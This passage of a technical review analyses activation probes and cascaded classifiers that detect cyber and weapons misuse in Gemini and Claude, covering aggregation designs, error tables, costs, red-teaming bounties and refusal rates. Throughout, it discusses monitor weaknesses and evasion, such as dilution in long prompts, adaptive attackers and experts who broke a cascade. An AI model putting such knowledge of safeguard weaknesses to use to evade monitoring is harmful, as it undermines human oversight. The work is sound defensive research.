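Attention-weighted aggregation is of limited help in very long prompts. Suppose the probe gives each token of the attack about 148 times the weight of a harmless token (a difference of 5 before the exponential). In a 200-token prompt, the attack then receives 98% of the total weight. In the 900,000-token prompt, it receives 0.8%, because the small weights of so many harmless tokens add up to nearly the whole total.

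The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments limits this competition to ten tokens at a time. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result:

score = highest over t of [ Σⱼ aⱼ · vⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ ], with j running from t − 9 to t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and aⱼ its attention weight. Because the weights are normalised within the window, code elsewhere in the prompt can't reduce the score of a window that lies inside the attack. The rolling window comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who took simple averages over 40 tokens.

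A related design, MultiMax, goes further and uses single tokens. Each of its heads has its own way of scoring tokens and contributes the highest score it finds anywhere in the prompt, and the probe adds up these maxima. The results on long inputs were:

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Weighted error, all test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
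| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Rolling window with attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

The percentages of missed attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, of which the mean linear probe missed 229, the attention probe 203 and the selected probe seven. With so few prompts, the selected probe's true miss rate could be from about 1.5% to 6%, but it is clearly lower than those of the two averaging probes. Although the attention probe failed on this test set, the same design did very well on the public datasets about truth and ethics, where all texts were short, and it missed only 10% of short attacks in this study.

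By contrast, the 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long attack but flagged 82.14% of the harmless long inputs, compared with 1.12% of the short ordinary prompts. This is partly because the maximum score tends to rise with the number of tokens. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. A threshold that works on short prompts can therefore be far too low for long ones.

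Adding up the maxima of several heads probably makes this worse, because each head can take its maximum from a different place. Twenty unrelated lines of code can then produce a high score when no single passage looks like an attack. The rolling-window probe gives a high score only with support from a run of neighbouring tokens.

How a probe combines scores in training also matters. When Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe in the usual way and used maxima only in the test, it missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long inputs. The linear probe with a running average flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security, probably because these contain many short passages that look suspicious out of context.

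Training on long inputs also solves the problem, as the last row of the table shows, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations of long prompts don't fit in the accelerator chips' memory, so the software has to keep moving them in and out. The selected probe, trained only on short inputs, had nearly the same weighted error.

Running a probe on a long input is much cheaper than training on one. An attention probe doesn't have to recompute its average for each new token. It only needs to store the current average A and the sum Z of the unnormalised weights so far. When a token arrives with score v and unnormalised weight e^s, the update is

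new A = A + β · (v − A), with β = e^s / (Z + e^s)

and Z increases by e^s. The work therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the memory doesn't grow at all. A rolling-window probe can work in a similar way if it stores the last ten tokens' scores and weights and the highest average so far.

### Searching for better designs

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to search for probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. It started from an attention probe and produced about 2,500 variants. The researchers examined two of them, and both use maxima over tokens, which the starting program didn't. The final one also uses each head's lowest score. Its weighted error was 2.53%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe, a difference well within the noise.

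This comparison between software and human designers is not quite fair. The scores that guided AlphaEvolve included results on long inputs, whereas Kramár and colleagues did not train the selected probe on such inputs. Some of the apparent progress during the search also came from luck, because the same design can get noticeably different scores depending on its random starting weights.

The researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the run with the lowest validation error, to reduce the influence of luck in the main comparison. Compared with a typical run, this lowered the test error by a mean of 0.8 percentage points across designs, but a median of only 0.3. The choice of design mattered more, since a typical run of the best design had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the mean linear probe.

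### Probes against prompted language models

Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language-model classifiers. The main results don't support this. The probe in question is a variant of the selected one that takes single-token maxima at test time:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Selected probe | Variant with maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
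| Ordinary prompts flagged, short | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary prompts flagged, long | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.23% | 1.85% |
| Security requests flagged, short | 14.09% | 6.71% | 25.50% | 6.71% | 12.75% |
| Security conversations flagged | 19.67% | 13.11% | 14.75% | 11.48% | 11.48% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.01% | 11.37% | 8.58% | 8.12% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 13.51% | 20.85% | 27.41% | 26.25% | 22.01% |
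| Long attacks missed | 6.06% | 13.42% | 55.41% | 3.03% | 1.73% |
| Weighted error | 2.04% | 2.21% | 3.71% | 2.64% | 2.50% |

Both probes have a higher weighted error than Flash and Pro and a lower one than Flash Lite. The latest version of the paper still contains both the claim and these figures. (The weighted error also includes the adversarial prompts, which defeated every method some of the time.)

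The selected probe was better than Flash at telling legitimate security work from attacks, since it missed the same share of short attacks but flagged about half as many short, legitimate security requests. This may be because the probe was trained on prompts labelled by experts, while Flash received only written instructions. Better instructions don't seem to be an easy fix, as none of eight alternative prompts reduced both the false alarms on ordinary use and the missed short attacks. Flash did better on attacks that develop over several turns, of which the probe's training set had only 41 examples.

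The 0.6-point difference in weighted error between Flash and the selected probe is less reliable than it appears, because about a third of it comes from four extra flags by the probe on long ordinary prompts. The probe flagged ten of these prompts and Flash flagged six. The set has only 812 prompts, but its error rate has a large weight.

Kramár and colleagues report wide, overlapping error bars for most of the methods. The error bars for language models show how much the result could vary with another sample of test prompts, while those for probes show how much it could vary with another 100 training runs. Because the probes' error bars leave out the uncertainty from the test sample, the gap between probes and language models is more uncertain than the error bars suggest.

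The ranking also depends on the weights. In an earlier version of the analysis, missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5. Kramár and colleagues changed it because the resulting thresholds let too many attacks through, and they published both sets of results. Under the old weighting, the selected probe had an error of 0.88% and Flash 1.32%:

| Selected probe | Missed attacks weighted 1 | Missed attacks weighted 5 |
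|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Short security requests flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |

An operator can adjust a probe's threshold to suit new weights, as the table shows. The prompted classifier gives only a yes-or-no answer, so its decisions stay the same whatever the weights. An operator who cares mainly about false alarms would therefore have reason to prefer the probe, and one who cares more about missed attacks would have reason to prefer Flash if cost didn't matter.

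### A probe that refers doubtful cases

The probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper to run, a large enough difference to matter. But if one in 10,000 short coding prompts were an attack, the selected probe's false-positive rate of 0.7% would mean that only about 1.3% of the prompts it flagged were attacks.

Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in a cascade, in which a cheap classifier passes only some cases to a more expensive one. The cascade has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

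- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the system accepts the input.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, the system flags it.
- If the score lies between them, Flash decides.

Moving the thresholds apart sends more inputs to Flash, which raises the cost. To find the best pair of thresholds for each budget, the researchers start with a system that sends everything to Flash. They then let the probe take over the lowest-scoring inputs, which it accepts, and the highest-scoring ones, which it flags. Each input the probe handles saves one call to Flash and changes the total error by a known amount. Decisions at one end don't affect decisions at the other, so the procedure can always take the next group of inputs from whichever end adds less error per call saved.

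The added error can be negative because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong, so a cascade can be more accurate than either one alone. For example, a legitimate security request that Flash would flag may have a very low probe score.

The cascade with the lowest error sent about 8% of inputs to Flash and had a lower error than Flash alone, which scored 2.04%. Kramár and colleagues say that beating Flash costs roughly one fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. These figures are hard to reconcile, since sending 8% of inputs to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much if all inputs cost the same, and an appendix gives 3% for what seems to be the same setting. The one-fiftieth figure may belong to a cheaper setting that also beat Flash, or Flash may have received few of the long, expensive inputs.

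The cascade's advantage in accuracy is also uncertain. Kramár and colleagues plotted the results for many thresholds on the test data and picked the lowest point. Sending everything to Flash is one of the points on that curve, so the lowest point could not have been worse than Flash. Choosing the best of many settings after seeing the results also makes the cascade look somewhat better than it would on new data. The cost saving is much larger than this possible bias and is the stronger argument for a cascade.

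The share of inputs that need a second opinion would also differ in production. Attacks make up a large part of the test data but only a tiny part of real traffic, and most ordinary prompts are presumably easy for the probe to accept.

An earlier cascade by McKenzie and colleagues sent the inputs whose probe scores were closest to the median to a language model, then averaged the two scores. For a given amount of computation, this outperformed either method alone, even with some language models that were less accurate than the probe. But half of the test cases were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between the classes. In traffic with one attack per 10,000 inputs, the median would lie among ordinary prompts, and the language model would receive cases that the probe could already settle. Fixed thresholds such as τ₁ and τ₂ avoid this problem.

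### Where the probes run

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the successful deployment of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. They don't name the products, and their results come from the test sets, not live traffic. The paper therefore supports the claim that such probes are practical enough to deploy, but it doesn't show how many attacks they stop or how often they interrupt legitimate work.

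Google has since released a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers runtime safeguards, account monitoring after launch and a trusted-access programme called Fairwind. Trusted access could reduce the problem of hard negatives if it lets verified security professionals work under looser thresholds, since the text of a request can't establish who sent it.

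An article on Gemini 4 Argon in the Italian technology site Punto Informatico describes three layers of real-time protection against misuse. The second layer uses internal components to catch harmful inputs that look harmless. These could be activation probes or other detectors built into the model, so the article doesn't show whether Gemini 4 Argon uses the designs from the study.

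## Anthropic's probes for weapons-related exchanges

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built probes meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's probes for cyber misuse score a request before the model answers it. Anthropic's also score the answer as the model writes it, so the software can stop the text partway through. Anthropic's researchers ran the tests described below on the company's own models and largely on its own data.

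### Training data from written rules

Real requests for help with such weapons are rare, so the researchers generate training data. Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 for classifiers that are separate language models. The method starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about which kinds of content are permitted and restricted. The rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category, and other software then paraphrases and translates them.

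Texts are labeled by the category the model wrote them for. Developers can therefore retarget the detector by editing the rules and generating new text, without waiting for real violations. A second language model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise be labeled as harmful answers.

The separate classifiers made the guarded model 23.7% more expensive to run. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for cheaper detectors that reuse the guarded model's computation. They trained the detectors on about 70,000 generated prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The detectors classified only prompts, because most tokens a model processes are input.

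### Linear probes against partly retrained models

The researchers compared linear probes with partly retrained models. A partly retrained model shares all but the last layer or layers with the guarded model. It has its own copy of those final layers, trained for classification, so the guarded model stays unchanged. The baselines were separate classifiers of several sizes, which took between 0.6% and 25% as much compute to run as the guarded model.

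| Detector | Extra computation | Detection compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest one |
| Linear probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Last layer retrained | 4.25% | About equal to the one costing 25% |

(The costs are partly illustrative, because the architecture of the guarded model is confidential.)

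The moving-average probe uses the same training as the mean probe but scores each token separately. It then updates a running average m with each token's score p:

new m = 0.5 · p + 0.5 · old m

The prompt's score is the highest value that the average m reaches. The five most recent tokens account for 97% of m, so a short harmful passage can raise it even in a very long prompt. The probe with an added question works like Tillman and Mossing's and uses a question about harmful biological information.

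The comparison used the same low-false-positive AUC as He and colleagues did. The harmful test set contained about 4,000 generated prompts and 2,500 written by people who had attacked an earlier Anthropic system. The harmless prompts included many that only sound harmful.

Retraining more than one layer brought no clear improvement. On data similar to their training data, the partly retrained models also had a much higher loss than separate classifiers that did equally well on the test. A developer who compared the detectors only on generated prompts would have picked the wrong ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger model's activations generalise better to unfamiliar prompts.

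They also used each cheap detector as the first stage of a cascade, with a fully retrained copy of the largest model as the second. For harmless traffic, the cost is

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f · cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. If the moving-average probe passes on 5% of them to a classifier that costs as much as the guarded model, the overhead is 0.1% + 5%, or 5.1%. The best cascades cost less than a tenth as much as the large classifier alone, with no significant loss of accuracy.

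However, the attackers in the test data were trying to defeat a different detector, so a probe might do worse against people who can try again whenever it blocks them.

### One label and many scores

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) extended the method to answers. These detectors process the request together with the answer, and each label covers the whole exchange. But a probe that monitors generation has to score each token before the model has written the rest of the answer.

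Giving every token the label of its exchange can teach a probe to score harmless text too high. Suppose two exchanges have the same harmless opening, but only one later turns harmful. The opening's tokens are labelled 1 in that exchange and 0 in the other, so ordinary training pushes their scores towards 0.5.

The probe is linear. At each token, the software joins the activations from all layers into one long vector, and the probe computes a weighted sum z of its entries. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, this takes 188,416 weights and about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

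Training then averages z over the last 16 tokens, before the sigmoid:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging keeps a single misleading token from raising a flag. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1.4, which the sigmoid turns into 0.2. The average would rise above zero only if at least four of the 16 tokens scored 8.

As in SingProbe, high scores count more in the loss, which compares every averaged score with the exchange's label y:

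loss = Σₜ wₜ · CE(y, sigmoid(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ / τ)

The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. In an invented example with four positions, the first three belong to the opening and have an average score of −3, and the fourth has a score of 2.

| | Score z̄ | Weight w | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
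|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each opening position | −3 | 0.007 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| Last position | 2 | 0.980 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Total with equal weights | | | 2.32 | 0.57 |
| Total with the weights w | | | 0.18 | 2.09 |

If the exchange is harmful, the operator wants these scores, which are low for the harmless opening and high for the passage that follows. With equal weights, the probe would still have a loss of 2.32, nearly all of it from the opening. The weights w reduce the loss to 0.18, so training does little to raise the opening's scores.

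If the exchange is harmless, the last position is a false alarm. Equal weights would dilute it among the correct scores, but the weights w make it account for almost the entire loss. This heavy penalty is deliberate, because a single flag during generation blocks the rest of the output.

A long opening still has some influence. If 1,000 opening positions scored −3 and 50 later ones scored 2, the opening would have about 12% of the total weight. Its share shrinks as the probe learns to score harmless text lower, and would be below 1% if the opening positions scored −6.

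In use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window so that the software stores only one number between tokens instead of 16. Cunningham and colleagues did not train the probe with the moving average, so it runs under a slightly different rule from the one used in training.

### How this differs from labels on entities

Obeso and colleagues trained their error probe on marked entities, so it only has to find an error within a few tokens. The weapons probe is trained without such marks. Its own scores determine which parts of an exchange receive weight, and early in training those scores are mostly uninformative.

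The 16-token average would also work poorly for factual errors. If the two tokens of a wrong year score 8 and the 14 tokens around them score −2, the average is −0.75, and a probe with a threshold of zero misses the error. Harmful instructions usually continue for many sentences, so averaging loses little of their signal.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried Obeso and colleagues' training schedule, which gradually replaces separate token scores with a maximum. They took the maximum over all tokens generated so far, but this did worse than the weighted loss. A maximum passes the training signal to only one position, which matters more in a long exchange than in a five-token span.

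### Which parts of the design matter

Cunningham and colleagues trained this probe on Claude Sonnet 4. They used about a quarter of the available exchanges because using more did not help. A larger classifier supplied the labels as probabilities, but yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which people who had not contributed to the training data tried to obtain weapons-related information. A language model graded each answer against a list of the details that a harmful answer would contain. An attack counted as successful if the answer was harmful and the detector never flagged it. To make the detectors comparable, the researchers set each threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots.

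The probe let through the most attacks with neither averaging nor weighting, fewer with either one, and the fewest with both. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best, while much shorter or longer ones let more attacks through. Using all layers gave an attack success rate of about 1.4%, and using fewer was consistently worse. The 1.4% is apparently a share of all attempts, including those the model itself would have refused, so it is probably lower than the probe's miss rate on harmful answers.

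Because the classifier stayed linear throughout, this is better evidence for using more layers than Jiao and colleagues' comparison on harm benchmarks.

The probe missed fewer attacks than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as few as the larger, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Setting all thresholds on WildChat hides this difference, because few of its users ask about virology or toxic chemicals. Findings by He and colleagues on technical terms in expert text suggest the same weakness.

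### Combining a probe with a separate classifier

A probe can be useful alongside an equally good classifier if the two make different mistakes. Suppose their scores have random errors with equal variance and a correlation of ρ. Averaging the scores multiplies the error variance by (1 + ρ) / 2, which removes only 5% of it when ρ is 0.9 but 25% when ρ is 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues compared how the detectors ranked the attack attempts. The rankings of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of the two separate classifiers. The lower correlation is unlikely to come from noise in the probe's scores, as it would with a poor detector, because the probe was better than the smaller classifier.

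The combined results fit this account. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's let through far fewer attacks than either one alone, while adding the smaller classifier to the Haiku classifier helped only modestly. The researchers chose the averaging weights on the test data, which biases the results in favour of the combinations. This bias is probably small for the combination with the probe, since equal weights were close to the best ones.

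The training data can't explain the difference between the probe and the separate classifiers, because all of them were trained on the same kind of exchanges. The difference may arise because the probe uses a larger model's activations, or because a weighted sum makes different mistakes from a fine-tuned language model. Training a probe on the Haiku model's activations could help distinguish between these explanations.

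### The complete system

The final system runs the probe on every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the probe's score exceeds a low threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 processes the exchange too, and the system computes

final score = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier

The probe therefore decides which exchanges get a second look and also contributes slightly more than half of the final score. Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three predecessors. The computation in the table is relative to the first, and a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to at least six of eight dangerous questions:

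| System | Computation | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two separate classifiers | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with the probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about one fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier, but the probe accounts for only part of this saving. The cascade without a probe already needed 5.4 times less computation than the single classifier, because of newer models and more efficient software. Its first stage accounted for about 77% of its computation and sent about 10% of traffic to the second. Replacing the first stage with a probe, which needs almost no computation, lowers the cascade's figure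 in the table from 27.8% to 6.4%. The probe also sent only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which lowers the figure to 3.5%. The probe therefore reduced the system's computation by a factor of about eight.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary of the work for general readers, gives a total overhead of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the first generation's 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

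### What a flag rate of 0.05% means

The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system would have refused in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system scores real exchanges without acting on them. Some of the queries it would have refused may have been real violations, so at most 0.05% of all queries were false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues estimated false alarms on ordinary use only from test sets, so this is stronger evidence that a probe can run on a popular product without interrupting many people. But the rate doesn't show how many violations the system missed or how false alarms were distributed. If questions about biology and chemistry made up 1% of traffic and caused all the flags, the system would refuse 5% of those questions.

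The final system's 0.05% refusal rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured on production traffic when they rebuilt the earlier design for comparison. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but those two figures are not directly comparable. Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38% as an increase in refusals on Claude.ai traffic in an earlier period, with older classifiers.

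The two intermediate systems, which had no probe, had even lower refusal rates. In their abstract for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Cunningham and colleagues present the cascade without a probe as the production-grade system, with a refusal rate of 0.036%. The probe therefore helped mainly by reducing computation rather than refusals.

### Red-teaming as a measure

Red-teaming means asking people to break a system before real attackers try. A fixed test set doesn't measure how a detector performs against someone who changes a request after each failure, as real attackers are likely to do. Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 for attacks that worked across eight weapons-related questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half of the relevant details that a model without safeguards provided.

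Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and nobody obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

The final system's rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is the lowest in the table, but it is based on a single vulnerability. If the final system were as vulnerable as the cascade without a probe, there would still be about a 48% chance of participants finding at most one vulnerability in that many queries, assuming independent queries. At the original design's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The results are consistent with better protection, but they don't establish that the probe improved on the cascade before it.

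For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and increased the reward for attacks that worked on many questions. These changes probably helped the attackers, which would make the final result more impressive.

Whether an attack is found also depends on who is testing. Participants in the reward programme found no attack that worked on all eight questions against the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The UK and US government AI institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested versions of the system, but Cunningham and colleagues don't publish separate results from those tests.

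All of these results apply to the complete system, which includes Claude's own training to refuse harmful requests, the probe and the separate classifier. The red-teaming is some evidence that the probe is hard to evade, because an exchange that the probe scores as harmless never reaches the classifier. If attackers could easily have kept the score low, they would probably have got more answers. But they may also have failed because Claude refused.

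Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other classifiers, because an attacker has less control over a model's activations than over its output. Cunningham and colleagues had raised the possibility in 2025 that a probe might be less robust than a separate classifier, because it is part of the model under attack. Red-teaming the probe and the classifier separately, with the same model and questions, would help show which is more robust.

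### The same design for cyber misuse

By July 2026, Anthropic was also using the two-stage design to detect harmful cyber use. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes flagged exchanges to a trained classifier. The probe's and classifier's verdicts together determine the decision. For chemical and biological weapons, the card lists real-time classifier guards but doesn't mention a probe, so it doesn't confirm that the weapons probe is still in use.

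Retargeting the probes required new data, so the researchers collected exchanges that violated the cyber rules, modified them to resemble the attacks they were most concerned about, and added new attacks from automated red-teaming. They gave more weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse easier.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes the probe's task more broadly. The probe escalates any traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity to the classifier, which makes the finer decision. Recognising a topic is usually easier than judging intent, so this division suits a linear probe, which takes little compute, as long as the classifier can handle the volume.

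Anthropic accepts more false alarms here than on weapons. The classifiers for Fable 5.1 flagged essentially all harmful examples in Anthropic's coverage test, but the company says they will still block some harmless work and are more likely to do so than the Opus 5 classifiers. A flag has milder consequences than it does on weapons. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the flagged request instead, and vetted security professionals can apply for exemptions.

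The classifiers for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, blocked searches for vulnerabilities in both source code and compiled programs. For Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic allows these searches in source code, which defenders usually have, but still blocks them in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to be looking. Whether a request is a violation can therefore depend on the kind of file that comes with it.
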